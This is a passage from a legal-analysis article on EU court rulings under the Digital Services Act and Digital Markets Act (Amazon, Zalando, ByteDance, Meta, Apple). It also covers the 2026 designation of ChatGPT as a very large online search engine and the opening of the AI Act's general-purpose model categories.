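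On the merits, Amazon first argued that the duties violated its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The General Court agreed that the duties interfere with this freedom, since they can be expensive and require changes to how a company works. But because the legislature has broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, the court would find the interference unjustified only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose. It was therefore not enough for Amazon to show that the legislature could have chosen something less burdensome.

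Amazon made three main arguments about risk. The first was that a "systemic" risk requires a system. Banks are interconnected, it argued, so the failure of one can spread to others, but marketplaces are independent of each other. The General Court replied that "systemic" in the DSA refers to risks that affect society as a whole because a service reaches a significant part of the population.

Second, Amazon argued that customers' comments and advertisements on a marketplace mostly concern products, and so have little to do with elections, public health or human dignity. The judges pointed to Amazon's own terms, which prohibit political advertising, discriminatory content and advertisements that show children in dangerous situations. Those rules would be unnecessary if nobody could use the site in these ways. Amazon also acknowledged that marketplaces can be used to sell illegal products.

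The third point was that dangerous products are more common on small marketplaces, which care less about their reputation. This is the strongest objection to a threshold based on size, and the General Court did not refute it. The court held that even a careful marketplace can expose a very large number of people to illegal goods if its checks fail in future. It had given Zalando the same answer when the company argued that it selects its sellers carefully. The threshold therefore measures how much harm a failure could do but is a poor guide to how likely one is.

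Amazon and the German e-commerce association bevh, which also supported Zalando, suggested that the legislature could have used qualitative criteria, or a presumption that companies could rebut, as in the DMA. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when drafting the DSA, but decided that assessing each platform would create legal uncertainty and take longer. Neither Amazon nor bevh disputed that the process would be longer and costlier. The General Court held that these criteria would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needed for supervision.

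Amazon's argument from equal treatment involved several comparisons. The table shows how the General Court answered them.

| Amazon's comparison | Amazon's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces and social networks | they pose different risks, so the law should not treat them alike | marketplaces can also cause many of the listed risks |
| Large and small marketplaces | illegal goods are more common on small ones | a large one exposes more people if something goes wrong |
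| EU-wide platforms and platforms popular in one country | a national platform can affect a national election just as much | the DSA addresses risks at EU level, which are less likely below 45 million |
| Marketplaces and shops that sell only their own goods | both sell to consumers online | a marketplace spreads other people's information, which it does not necessarily know |

The General Court's answer about national platforms means that a platform used by everyone in Poland and nobody elsewhere would stay below the threshold. The court accepted this because a general rule only has to avoid distinctions that are arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. It did not examine whether the threshold should be 5% or 20% of the EU population, and Amazon's proposed alternatives did not include a different number.

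The judges reasoned that marketplaces, unlike ordinary shops, can help to spread illegal content "without their knowledge and without them incurring liability", because hosts have an exemption from liability that shops do not. The special duties in effect balance that exemption. This reasoning became less secure in June 2026, when the Court of Justice withdrew the exemption from providers whose algorithms determine how they pass on users' information. Marketplaces that rank offers in their own interest may now lose the exemption that helped to justify their duties. The point about knowledge still holds, since Amazon cannot know everything its several million sellers publish.

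Amazon's arguments based on its other rights also failed. The General Court agreed that requiring Amazon to offer recommendations without profiling restricts its commercial expression, but considered this justified because customers can choose either version. For the advertising repository and researchers' access to data, which can reveal confidential information, the court applied a stricter test, whether the interference was limited to what was strictly necessary. It found that both duties met this test. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and the repository does not include how successful an advertisement was, which Amazon considered the most sensitive information.

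Amazon's evidence was weak throughout its case. The company claimed that changing its computer systems would be a considerable burden but gave no estimate of the cost. Its economic study on advertising relied on research from 1953, and the judges doubted that research applied to online platforms. The summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) emphasises the legislature's broad discretion, but better evidence might at least have tested the limits of that discretion.

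### Stripchat: a challenge that outlived the designation

In 2024, the Cypriot company Technius challenged the designation of its site Stripchat as a "very large" platform. The Commission dropped the designation in 2025, according to Peers, but Technius continued its case.

On 14 October 2026 the General Court decided that Technius still had an interest in a ruling, so the case should not be closed without one. According to the official summary in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), Technius alleged breaches of legal certainty and equal treatment, as Zalando had, and complained that the Commission had not given adequate reasons or respected the company's right to be heard. Germany, the European Parliament, the Council and the free speech organisation Article 19 supported the Commission. The General Court upheld the designation, as Baldari (2026) reported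 in *Il Tribunale UE conferma* for the news site Eunews.

The EU courts allow a case to continue if annulment could still benefit the company. Withdrawing a designation ends the duties for the future, but the period when they applied can still cost the company money. The Commission set a supervisory fee for Stripchat on 26 November 2025. Technius filed a separate action against that decision in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*. The October ruling also means that the Commission cannot necessarily avoid a judgment on a disputed designation by withdrawing it.

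### The pending appeals

None of the rulings on designation is final yet. This is based on Peers' summary of the litigation, updated on 18 October 2026, and the rules on time limits.

| Case | Stage |
|---|---|
| Zalando (C-724/25 P) | appeal pending before the Court of Justice |
| Amazon (C-40/26 P) | appeal pending before the Court of Justice |
| Commission against the Amazon judgment (C-47/26 P) | cross-appeal pending before the Court of Justice |
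| Technius (T-134/24) | lost on 14 October 2026; it has until late December to appeal |
| Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos | pending before the General Court |

Google has also challenged the designation of Google Shopping. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of designated services, with ChatGPT designated as a search engine. This brought the number of companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

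Some companies have asked the judges to suspend particular duties until their cases are decided. In September 2023 the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish the advertising repository, but the Commission appealed and the Court of Justice restored the duty in March 2024. Pornhub and XVideos later asked for similar suspensions and failed.

The Commission won the Amazon case but lost its objection that a company cannot attack the threshold and its consequences when it challenges a designation. Its cross-appeal presumably concerns that objection. If the Court of Justice agrees with the Commission, companies might have to wait for a decision enforcing a particular duty before they could contest it.

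Zalando's appeal to the Court of Justice is limited to points of law, so it is unlikely to reopen the finding that Zalando could not separate users who saw other sellers' listings from those who did not. Zalando can still argue that the Commission had no right to presume that all of them had, and that a shop which edits its sellers' listings is not an online platform. The June 2026 ruling on algorithms gives the second argument some support, if the Court applies that ruling's narrow reading of "storage" to the DSA as well. But the largest social networks could then use the same argument, so the Court is more likely to keep the General Court's distinction between a host's duties and its protection from liability.

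## 2024 to 2026: what it takes to rebut a presumption based on size

Unlike the DSA, the DMA lets a company above its numerical thresholds argue that it is not a gatekeeper. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to test in court how strong that argument has to be.

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. It covers listed types of service, called core platform services, including social networks, app stores, browsers and messaging. A gatekeeper must follow a fixed set of rules for each service that the Commission names in its decision. The legal requirements for being a gatekeeper contain no figures, but the Commission may presume that a company meets them if it reaches certain thresholds.

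| Requirement | When the Commission presumes it |
|---|---|
| significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a worldwide market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
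| an entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

A company that reaches all of these thresholds may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is nevertheless not a gatekeeper, because of the circumstances in which its service operates. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them immediately. If they do, it may open a market investigation, a longer inquiry that postpones any designation.

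### What ByteDance conceded, and the standard it had to meet

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. It argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, that ByteDance did not meet all the thresholds, and that its evidence rebutted the presumptions in any case. The Commission classified TikTok as a social network and designated ByteDance on 5 September. ByteDance sued, and the General Court (2024) dismissed its action on 17 July 2024.

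By then ByteDance no longer disputed that TikTok was a social network or that it met the thresholds, which it exceeded easily with 125 million end users in the EU in 2022. Several of ByteDance's remaining arguments assumed that people use TikTok mainly to watch videos, unlike "real" social networks such as Facebook. The judges rejected these arguments partly because they reopened a classification that the company had not challenged.

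The General Court confirmed that a company may use arguments without figures, as both sides had agreed, but an argument must relate directly to one of the presumptions. A recital also excludes economic arguments about market definition or the efficiency of a company's conduct. ByteDance's more general complaints, such as that designation would burden a challenger and defeat the purpose of the law, therefore did not count.

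ByteDance argued that the Commission had to investigate if the company raised doubts or produced prima facie evidence. The General Court found this standard too low for a provision that contains the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". It required the company's case against a presumption to have a "high degree of plausibility". But the court also said that the Commission, which had once written that ByteDance needed "convincing" evidence, would have been wrong to demand conclusive evidence.

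### Low revenue in Europe and a fortune made in China

ByteDance was the only gatekeeper below the threshold for EU revenue, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*. The Commission relied on ByteDance's worldwide market value instead. ByteDance replied that this value came mostly from China and indicated little about its prospects in Europe.

The General Court rejected this argument because the threshold refers to the value of the whole company, and ByteDance could spend money earned in China on expanding in the EU. ByteDance had to prove any claim that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, and TikTok's rapid growth in Europe suggested that they did not.

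The Commission had also dismissed ByteDance's low EU revenue as irrelevant because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial thresholds. This was an error of law. The legislature chose EU revenue as a sign of a company's impact, so a low figure can help to rebut the presumption when combined with other evidence. It cannot do so alone, because a company would then in effect have to meet both thresholds for the presumption to hold. The error made no difference because ByteDance's other arguments on this point had failed.

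### Whether TikTok was an important gateway

Most of the dispute concerned the second requirement, which Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* describes as the most contentious part of the judgment.

ByteDance argued that it lacked an ecosystem, meaning a set of connected services, such as Meta's or Alphabet's, that makes it harder for users to leave. The General Court agreed that an ecosystem is relevant but held that a single service can be a gateway without one. ByteDance also had not supported its claim by describing how its own services relate to each other, although it was best placed to do so. TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, whether or not it had an ecosystem.

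ByteDance next relied on "multi-homing", the use of several competing services in parallel. According to its figures, 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook. But for every network in its data, more than 65% of users also used two other platforms. If multi-homing on that scale were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers social networks. ByteDance had not given the Commission any data on how much time people spent on each service, and the Commission had found that TikTok's users, especially young ones, spent more time there than on other networks.

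ByteDance added that businesses did not depend on TikTok because they could reach the same people elsewhere. The General Court held that a gateway need not be the only channel. It is enough that the service is an important channel and that a business needs an account on it to reach people there. Most social networks meet that second condition.

On size, ByteDance calculated that TikTok had between 5% and 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. It compared itself with Microsoft, which had persuaded the Commission that its search engine Bing and its browser Edge might not be important gateways. But ByteDance had not given the Commission its calculation. The judges refused to consider it for that reason, and noted that it included YouTube, which belongs to a different category. Microsoft had submitted its figures on time, and they were much more striking:

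| Service | Share of its category | Compared with a leading rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 3.6% | 25 times smaller than Google Search |
| Edge | 5.8% | 10 times smaller than Google Chrome |
| TikTok | no figure submitted in time | about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram |

The Commission did not designate Edge as a gatekeeper, and Opera, a competing browser company, challenged that decision. *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Opera lost its case on 2 September 2026. The official headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) lists the presumption, the market investigation and the Commission's duty to give reasons among the issues. These cases do not show where, between half and a tenth of a leading rival's size, a company begins to have a realistic chance of rebutting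 the presumption.

Finally, ByteDance pointed to its modest advertising income and the low engagement of its registered business users. The Commission had called this irrelevant because the DMA treats online advertising as a separate type of service. The court held that this was a second error of law, since advertisers and viewers use the same platform and businesses commonly reach customers through advertising. But it found ByteDance's evidence too weak. TikTok had introduced business registration only in 2022, in some countries, and registration was voluntary. The figures also left out businesses that reach customers with ordinary videos or by paying influencers.

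### A challenger can become a gatekeeper

ByteDance argued that its position was not entrenched, citing the success of two imitations of TikTok, Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts, and the number of users who had left TikTok. The General Court observed that more users had joined than left. It also held that the DMA is meant above all to let companies that are not gatekeepers compete, so competition from Meta and Alphabet, which are gatekeepers themselves, proved little. Even if TikTok was a challenger in 2018, it could still be a gatekeeper five years later.

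ByteDance tried at the hearing to add to its argument competitors that were not gatekeepers. Its notification already included some of the data on them, but under the gateway requirement. The judges did not allow ByteDance to use the data for a different requirement, because a company must state which requirement each argument concerns.

The General Court relied heavily on TikTok's growth to answer the arguments about barriers in Europe, the missing ecosystem and departing users. Each answer is reasonable, but together they leave a fast-growing company with few arguments, because the facts that make it a challenger are also evidence against it.

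The Commission also never told ByteDance that it thought the company did have an ecosystem, which included the video-editing app CapCut, so ByteDance could not respond. The General Court found a breach of the right to be heard but left the decision in place, because the Commission's other reasons had assumed that there was no ecosystem. An error leads to annulment only if it could have affected the outcome, and few errors could when the company must meet a high standard and its evidence is weak.

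### Advocate General Biondi's opinion

ByteDance's appeal reached the Grand Chamber on 12 May 2026. It was the first dispute over gatekeeper status to come before the Court of Justice, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). ByteDance argued that it only had to "call into question" its status, not prove it wrong (Crofts, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, MLex, 2026).

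Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed on 15 October that the Court dismiss the appeal. Schrepel analyses his opinion point by point. Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he takes to mean that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling" and have no obvious weak points. The company would still not have to prove that it is not a gatekeeper.

Biondi calls the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" "unfortunate". The DMA uses the word to describe how unusual it is for a company above the thresholds not to be a gatekeeper. The General Court applied it to the strength of the arguments, which could suggest that only extraordinary evidence would be enough. That difference may explain the criticism, although Biondi did not propose a lower standard.

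On market investigations, Biondi goes further than the General Court in companies' favor. The DMA provides that the Commission "may" open one when a company's arguments meet the standard. Biondi reads this as leaving the Commission no discretion, so it "cannot reject those arguments without opening a market investigation". This could matter a lot in practice. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a report on the May hearing, states that every company that obtained such an investigation avoided designation.

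Biondi says a company must file all its rebuttal evidence with the notification and cannot add any later. The General Court had allowed a narrow exception for points that the Commission first raised in its decision and that the company had been unable to comment on.

The Court of Justice asked Biondi to examine only two parts of ByteDance's first ground of appeal and the Commission's request to replace some of the General Court's reasoning. Biondi therefore gave no opinion on three parts of ByteDance's case. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

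### The objection from competition law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant market position. Schrepel argues that designation under the DMA, as Biondi interprets it, inverts how authorities must prove such an abuse.

| | Abuse of dominance | Designation as a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden of proof? | the authority | the company, once it reaches the thresholds |
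| How strong must the company's evidence be? | ordinary rules of evidence | a high degree of plausibility |
| When can the company submit evidence? | even for the first time before the General Court | with its notification |
| What must the authority do with it? | analyse evidence that the conduct could not exclude competitors | investigate further only if the evidence meets the standard |

He also found no earlier basis for the standard. In a database of 1,061 judgments, the phrase "high degree of plausibility" appeared only in the ByteDance ruling. Biondi cites six competition cases, but only on matters such as the scope of an appeal.

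The contrast is a little less sharp than the table suggests, because competition law also uses presumptions. Very large market shares normally count as evidence of dominance, but Schrepel notes that the Commission must still build a case around that evidence, and a company can answer it under the ordinary rules.

Defenders of the DMA reply that the legislature wanted something different from competition law, where abuse cases begin after the harm, require long investigations of complex facts and cover only dominant companies. The General Court justified the presumptions and the strict rules on evidence by the need for speed. At the May hearing, as Hong reported, ByteDance's lawyers complained that a law against entrenched empires was catching growing challengers. The Commission answered that TikTok's growth was the reason to regulate it, since regulators had to act before a platform became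 untouchable. Verfassungsblog (2024) adds that designation is not a punishment and does not require proof of anti-competitive behaviour.

This answer is convincing on the burden of proof and on deadlines. A company knows its own service better than the Commission does, and allowing new evidence in court would slow designations. The answer is less convincing for the evidence that helped Microsoft, which was about relative size. To show relative size, a company needs figures on its rivals, which the Commission can demand but ByteDance cannot. Schrepel does not accuse Biondi of an error, because he thinks the inversion is how the law was designed.

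### Meta wins on Marketplace

ByteDance tried to rebut the presumption, but Meta had more success with the earlier question of whether its service belonged to a listed category.

In September 2023 the Commission designated Meta for several services, including Facebook, the messaging service Messenger and Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods. Meta contested the designations for Messenger and Marketplace. As with ByteDance, the Commission had rejected Meta's rebuttal arguments without a market investigation, according to the General Court's *Meta Platforms Inc v European Commission* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the court upheld the designation for Messenger and annulled it for Marketplace.

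The Commission classified Marketplace as an online intermediation service, which must enable businesses to offer goods or services to consumers. Its criterion for identifying those businesses stopped working on 31 July 2023, when Meta limited how many listings each user could publish. The Commission adopted its decision five weeks later but, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains, relied only on data from the previous three years. This was an error of law, because judges assess a decision on the facts at the time of its adoption. The Commission also gave inadequate reasons, since it did not analyse the changes concretely and its arguments about them were "hypothetical and incomplete".

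The judgment did not decide that Marketplace had ceased to be an intermediation service. It had little immediate effect, since the Commission had removed Marketplace's status a year earlier, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026). It matters more for later disputes. The presumptions help the Commission show that a service is an important gateway, but it must still explain, on current facts, why the service fits the category. The ruling may also encourage companies to change a product shortly before a decision, although the Commission can respond by examining the change.

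### Where one service ends and the next begins

Whether a company reaches the thresholds also depends on what counts as one service. Meta argued that Messenger was integrated with Facebook, but the General Court treated it as a separate service because it has its own apps, people can use it without Facebook, and Meta promotes tools that let businesses contact users there. Meta also failed to reduce Messenger's user count, because the Commission did not have to leave out people who also use Facebook. One person can therefore count towards the threshold for both services.

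Apple operates five app stores for its different devices, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026), and wanted them treated as separate services. On 8 July 2026 the General Court held that they are a single core platform service because they share the purpose of connecting developers with users, as reported in Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The smaller stores therefore do not have to reach the thresholds on their own.

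Both results favoured the Commission, and they are consistent because the judges looked each time at what a service is for and whether it works independently. The Court of Justice had done much the same when it separated SkypeOut from the rest of Skype. Services that share a company, an account or a brand can still be separate, and one service can run on several devices.

Apple also sued over iMessage, a messaging service that the Commission had investigated but not designated. The General Court (2026) ruled those actions inadmissible, and its headnote includes the phrase "act not open to challenge". Apple therefore could not get a ruling on whether iMessage falls within one of the DMA's categories while Apple had no duties under the DMA for that service.

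## 2026: ChatGPT is classified as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. Meta and Apple had disputed how many services they ran, but ChatGPT is one product with one text box, and only part of what it does matches a category in the DSA. The legislature adopted the definition of a search engine in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

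### The definition, element by element

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine by four elements, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the definition in full.

| Element | ChatGPT with web access |
|---|---|
| Users enter queries on any subject, as a keyword, voice request, phrase "or other input" | met, since a prompt is such an input |
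| The queries serve to search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language | met when ChatGPT searches the web, but not when the model answers from its training alone |
| The service returns results "in any format" in which information related to the request can be found | probably met by a written summary, and more safely if it includes links |
| The service is an intermediary service | disputed |

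Under the second element, a chatbot without web access is not a search engine, however many people use it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall that they relied on this element in 2023, when OpenAI was about to connect ChatGPT to the web. OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT, and people can make it their browser's default search engine.

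On the third element, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that nothing prevents a search result from being a summary. Oster and Busch (2026) are a little stricter in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media authorities, accepting the classification where the system draws directly on the web and also displays search results with links. The legal scholar Joan Barata objected to the whole approach when the Commission was still considering it. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he distinguished tools that only assist a search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even answers that start from a search. He thought only some of ChatGPT's features were search in the strict sense.

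A product's main use matters less under Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act than it did under the old telecoms definition, which covered only services that consisted "wholly or mainly" in conveying signals and so excluded Gmail. Article 3(j) has no such words, so a product can qualify as a search engine because of one function, even if most people use it for something else.

The fourth element is the hardest because a search engine does not fit neatly into the DSA's categories of mere conduit, caching and hosting, since it collects pages that nobody asked it to store. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) would treat search engines as hosts. Oster and Busch find the Act's scheme incoherent on this point and prefer to treat search engines as a fourth kind of intermediary. Bassini raises the more basic worry that the law on intermediaries presupposes a provider that stays neutral towards other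 people's content, whereas a chatbot composes most of its output itself.

### What the Commission decided

The Commission gave its reasoning on ChatGPT in two sentences of a press release, reproduced in its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It said that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the Commission had still not published the decision itself three days later. He considered the classification reasonable, although some of the DSA's provisions fit chatbots badly because chatbots also create content. The Commission did not address the objection about neutrality in the press release.

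OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million average monthly recipients in the EU for ChatGPT search, which excludes people who chat without triggering a web search. ChatGPT therefore ranks between the two search engines already on the list, Google Search with 364 million declared recipients and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI calculated its own figure, as is usual under the DSA's counting rules, and the result partly depends on how often its software runs a search. But the figure is three and a half times the threshold, so no plausible change of method would have brought it below that level.

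Classifying ChatGPT took much longer than counting its users. In October 2025 OpenAI declared 120.4 million users of the search function, according to Euronews, and the Commission replied that it would have to assess the classification case by case. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported in February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter. It then needed five more months. Amazon, whose status was not in doubt, had waited about two months for its designation.

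Reports of the compliance date differ. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, PPC Land the end of December, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* the end of January 2027. The Commission's press release gives four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". If OpenAI received the decision on 31 August, the four months end on 31 December, which matches PPC Land's date.

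From then on OpenAI will have the duties that Amazon and Zalando contested, in addition to its duties under the AI Act as the provider of the underlying models. Several of them are awkward to apply to a chatbot:

- OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year and also before it releases any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Slaughter and May note that generative AI changes quickly through model updates and that there is little guidance on how to do this.
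- The duty to offer recommendations without profiling leads Bassini to ask when a chatbot can be said to contain a recommendation system at all. If answers adapted to a user's earlier conversations count, the duty could affect OpenAI's business model.
- The advertising repository is a new task for OpenAI, which began to show advertisements to European users on its Free and Go plans only in August 2026.
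- Researchers could use their access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, to study how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers, because the DSA lists media pluralism among the interests that a risk assessment has to cover.

### Hybrid services and "related systems"

The Commission had already classified a hybrid service, WhatsApp, as a very large online platform on 26 January 2026. It did so because of Channels, a feature that lets an organisation or a person broadcast to any number of followers. PPC Land reports that Channels has 51.7 million monthly users. The Commission did not count WhatsApp's private messaging, which does not fit the definition of a platform because the messages do not reach the public. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the same division for Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging.

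In these cases the Commission designates the whole product but applies the definition and the threshold only to the part that fits. Zalando was an exception because nobody could separate its two audiences. The method works well for WhatsApp, where channels are easy to tell from private chats, but less well for ChatGPT, where people type everything into the same box and the software often decides whether to search.

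Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, uses an election to show why the classification is difficult to apply. If someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the answer should now fall under the DSA, but if they go on to discuss whom to vote for, that part of the conversation may not, although either could contain misinformation.

Whether the DSA covers that second conversation depends on Article 34(1), which requires a provider to assess the risks from its service "and its related systems". The Commission said in its press release that it would gain powers to examine the functionalities behind the three newly designated services and, "where applicable, any related system", but it did not specify what ChatGPT's related systems are. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. Bassini considers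 it open whether the Commission will apply the Act only to the search features or to all of ChatGPT.

The broad reading has some support in how ChatGPT works, because its search and chat functions share a model and an interface. SkypeOut was independent of the rest of Skype, but it is hard to say the same of ChatGPT search now that OpenAI has merged it with the chat. However, the broad reading would also cover too much. If sharing a product were enough, WhatsApp's private messages would be a related system of Channels, and the Commission's decision to designate WhatsApp only for Channels would make little difference.

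A narrower reading is easier to defend. The search engine depends on the language model that writes its answers, so OpenAI has to assess that model, including its training and how it selects and ranks sources. Most resulting changes to the model would also affect ordinary conversations. Under this reading, however, OpenAI would not have to assess harm that arises only in conversation, such as dangerous advice to someone in distress, unless the search function contributed to it. Bassini goes further and thinks the Commission will be able to require measures inside the application to protect users' mental and physical wellbeing, possibly including emergency mechanisms.

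### Why the label matters for liability

The Commission could instead have classified ChatGPT as a platform, and therefore as a host that could claim the hosting exemption. Stan argues that this would have suited OpenAI because it would have implied that a model's answers are other people's material.

The argument is right about what a platform designation implies but overstates its effect. The designation would have given OpenAI a useful official statement to cite in court, but it would not have made the company immune from liability. The hosting exemption covers only information that a user provides, so a company can be a platform and still be fully liable for what it writes itself. In the Zalando case, the General Court also separated a platform's duties from a host's protection.

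Lorente and Gardhouse make a serious case for classifying ChatGPT as both a search engine and an online platform. They point out that it stores what users type, as well as custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users configure for a particular task. Custom GPTs that users share with the public come close to the ordinary definition of an online platform. Lorente and Gardhouse also find that ChatGPT's risks relating to illegal content, fundamental rights, democracy and public health are about as serious as those of the services already designated.

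This proposal would add duties to receive notices of illegal content and handle complaints, which apply to hosts and platforms but not to search engines. However, it covers what users enter, while most of the worry about chatbots is about their output. To designate ChatGPT as a very large platform, the Commission would also need 45 million people to see the shared material, and OpenAI's figure counts people who search.

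Oster and Busch conclude that AI answers are generally the provider's own content, most clearly when the model invents something, but also when it works from real sources, because it condenses, mixes and rewords them. They allow an exception where users can clearly see that the service is only reproducing someone else's content, and they treat the pages behind the links as third-party content. OpenAI could argue that the user asks for each answer, that software produces it automatically, and that the substance comes from other people's websites. The Court of Justice did accept in *Google France* that an automated service could be neutral, but a user who asks ChatGPT a question does not provide the answer.

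The Court's ruling of June 2026 on Coyote's driving assistant makes the exemption even less likely, because prioritising drivers' reports by algorithm interferes with them much less than rewriting them would. The case for the exemption is stronger for some uses of a chatbot, such as translating a defamatory article that a user pastes in, because the user supplies the content and the model only the wording. None of the Court's hosting cases so far has concerned text that the provider's own software composed.

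If Oster and Busch are right, a person defamed in a ChatGPT answer can sue OpenAI under ordinary national law without notifying it first. But the DSA may not give that person a notice procedure, because a search engine that is not a host does not have to provide one. Oster and Busch call this a gap and want the legislature to settle which liability rules and duties of care apply to AI answers.

### OpenAI's response and the other chatbots

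OpenAI has accepted the designation. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and that the company was preparing to comply. The time limit for a court challenge ran out in November, and none had become public by early December. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note. However, the spokesperson carefully referred to ChatGPT search rather than ChatGPT, so OpenAI can still dispute the Commission's powers over the chat function if the Commission tries to use them.

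Other chatbots can come under the strict rules without being designated themselves. In October 2025, the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

| Where the AI answers appear | Example | Position under the strict rules |
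|---|---|---|
| inside a designated search engine | Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results | part of Google Search |
| inside a designated platform | Grok on the social network X | the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 |
| in a separate product with web search and at least 45 million recipients | ChatGPT | designated for its search function |
| in a separate product without web search | a chatbot that answers only from its training | not a search engine |

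Google is in some ways more exposed than OpenAI because its AI Overviews appear within a service that is entirely a search engine, so it cannot easily argue that they are something else. The German research organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises any provider of a separate AI assistant with live web search to study the decision closely, since the Commission considered what the service does rather than what its provider calls it.

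The search engine label can also benefit chatbot providers. The DMA obliges Google to share search data with competing search engines, and in July 2026 the Commission decided that chatbots meeting the definition of a search engine can qualify for that data, according to Search Engine Journal. By late September, Google had challenged this order and another requiring it to help AI rivals such as OpenAI gain access to its services. Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and cause irreversible harm to European users, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the DMA also regulates search engines, so OpenAI could itself become a gatekeeper if it met the Act's thresholds.

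## 2024 to 2026: the AI Act's general-purpose and systemic-risk categories

ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the DSA because of how it responds to users' questions. The AI Act also regulates the models inside such products. It assigns models to its general-purpose and systemic-risk categories based on what they can do and, in practice, how much computation their developers used to train them.

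The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. The legislature chose the word "infers" to exclude software that only follows rules a person wrote. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, links to guidelines that help companies determine whether their software is an AI system. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, so a dispute about a model starts with the term "general-purpose AI model".

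Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of systemic-risk models cannot use this exemption. They must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

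### Significant generality

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" regardless of how it is placed on the market, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

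The Act does not set a standard for "competently" or a minimum for "wide range", and it is unclear how finely to divide tasks. Translating from French and translating from German could be two tasks or one. Recital 98 gives some guidance by treating models with at least a billion parameters as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from data without human labels.

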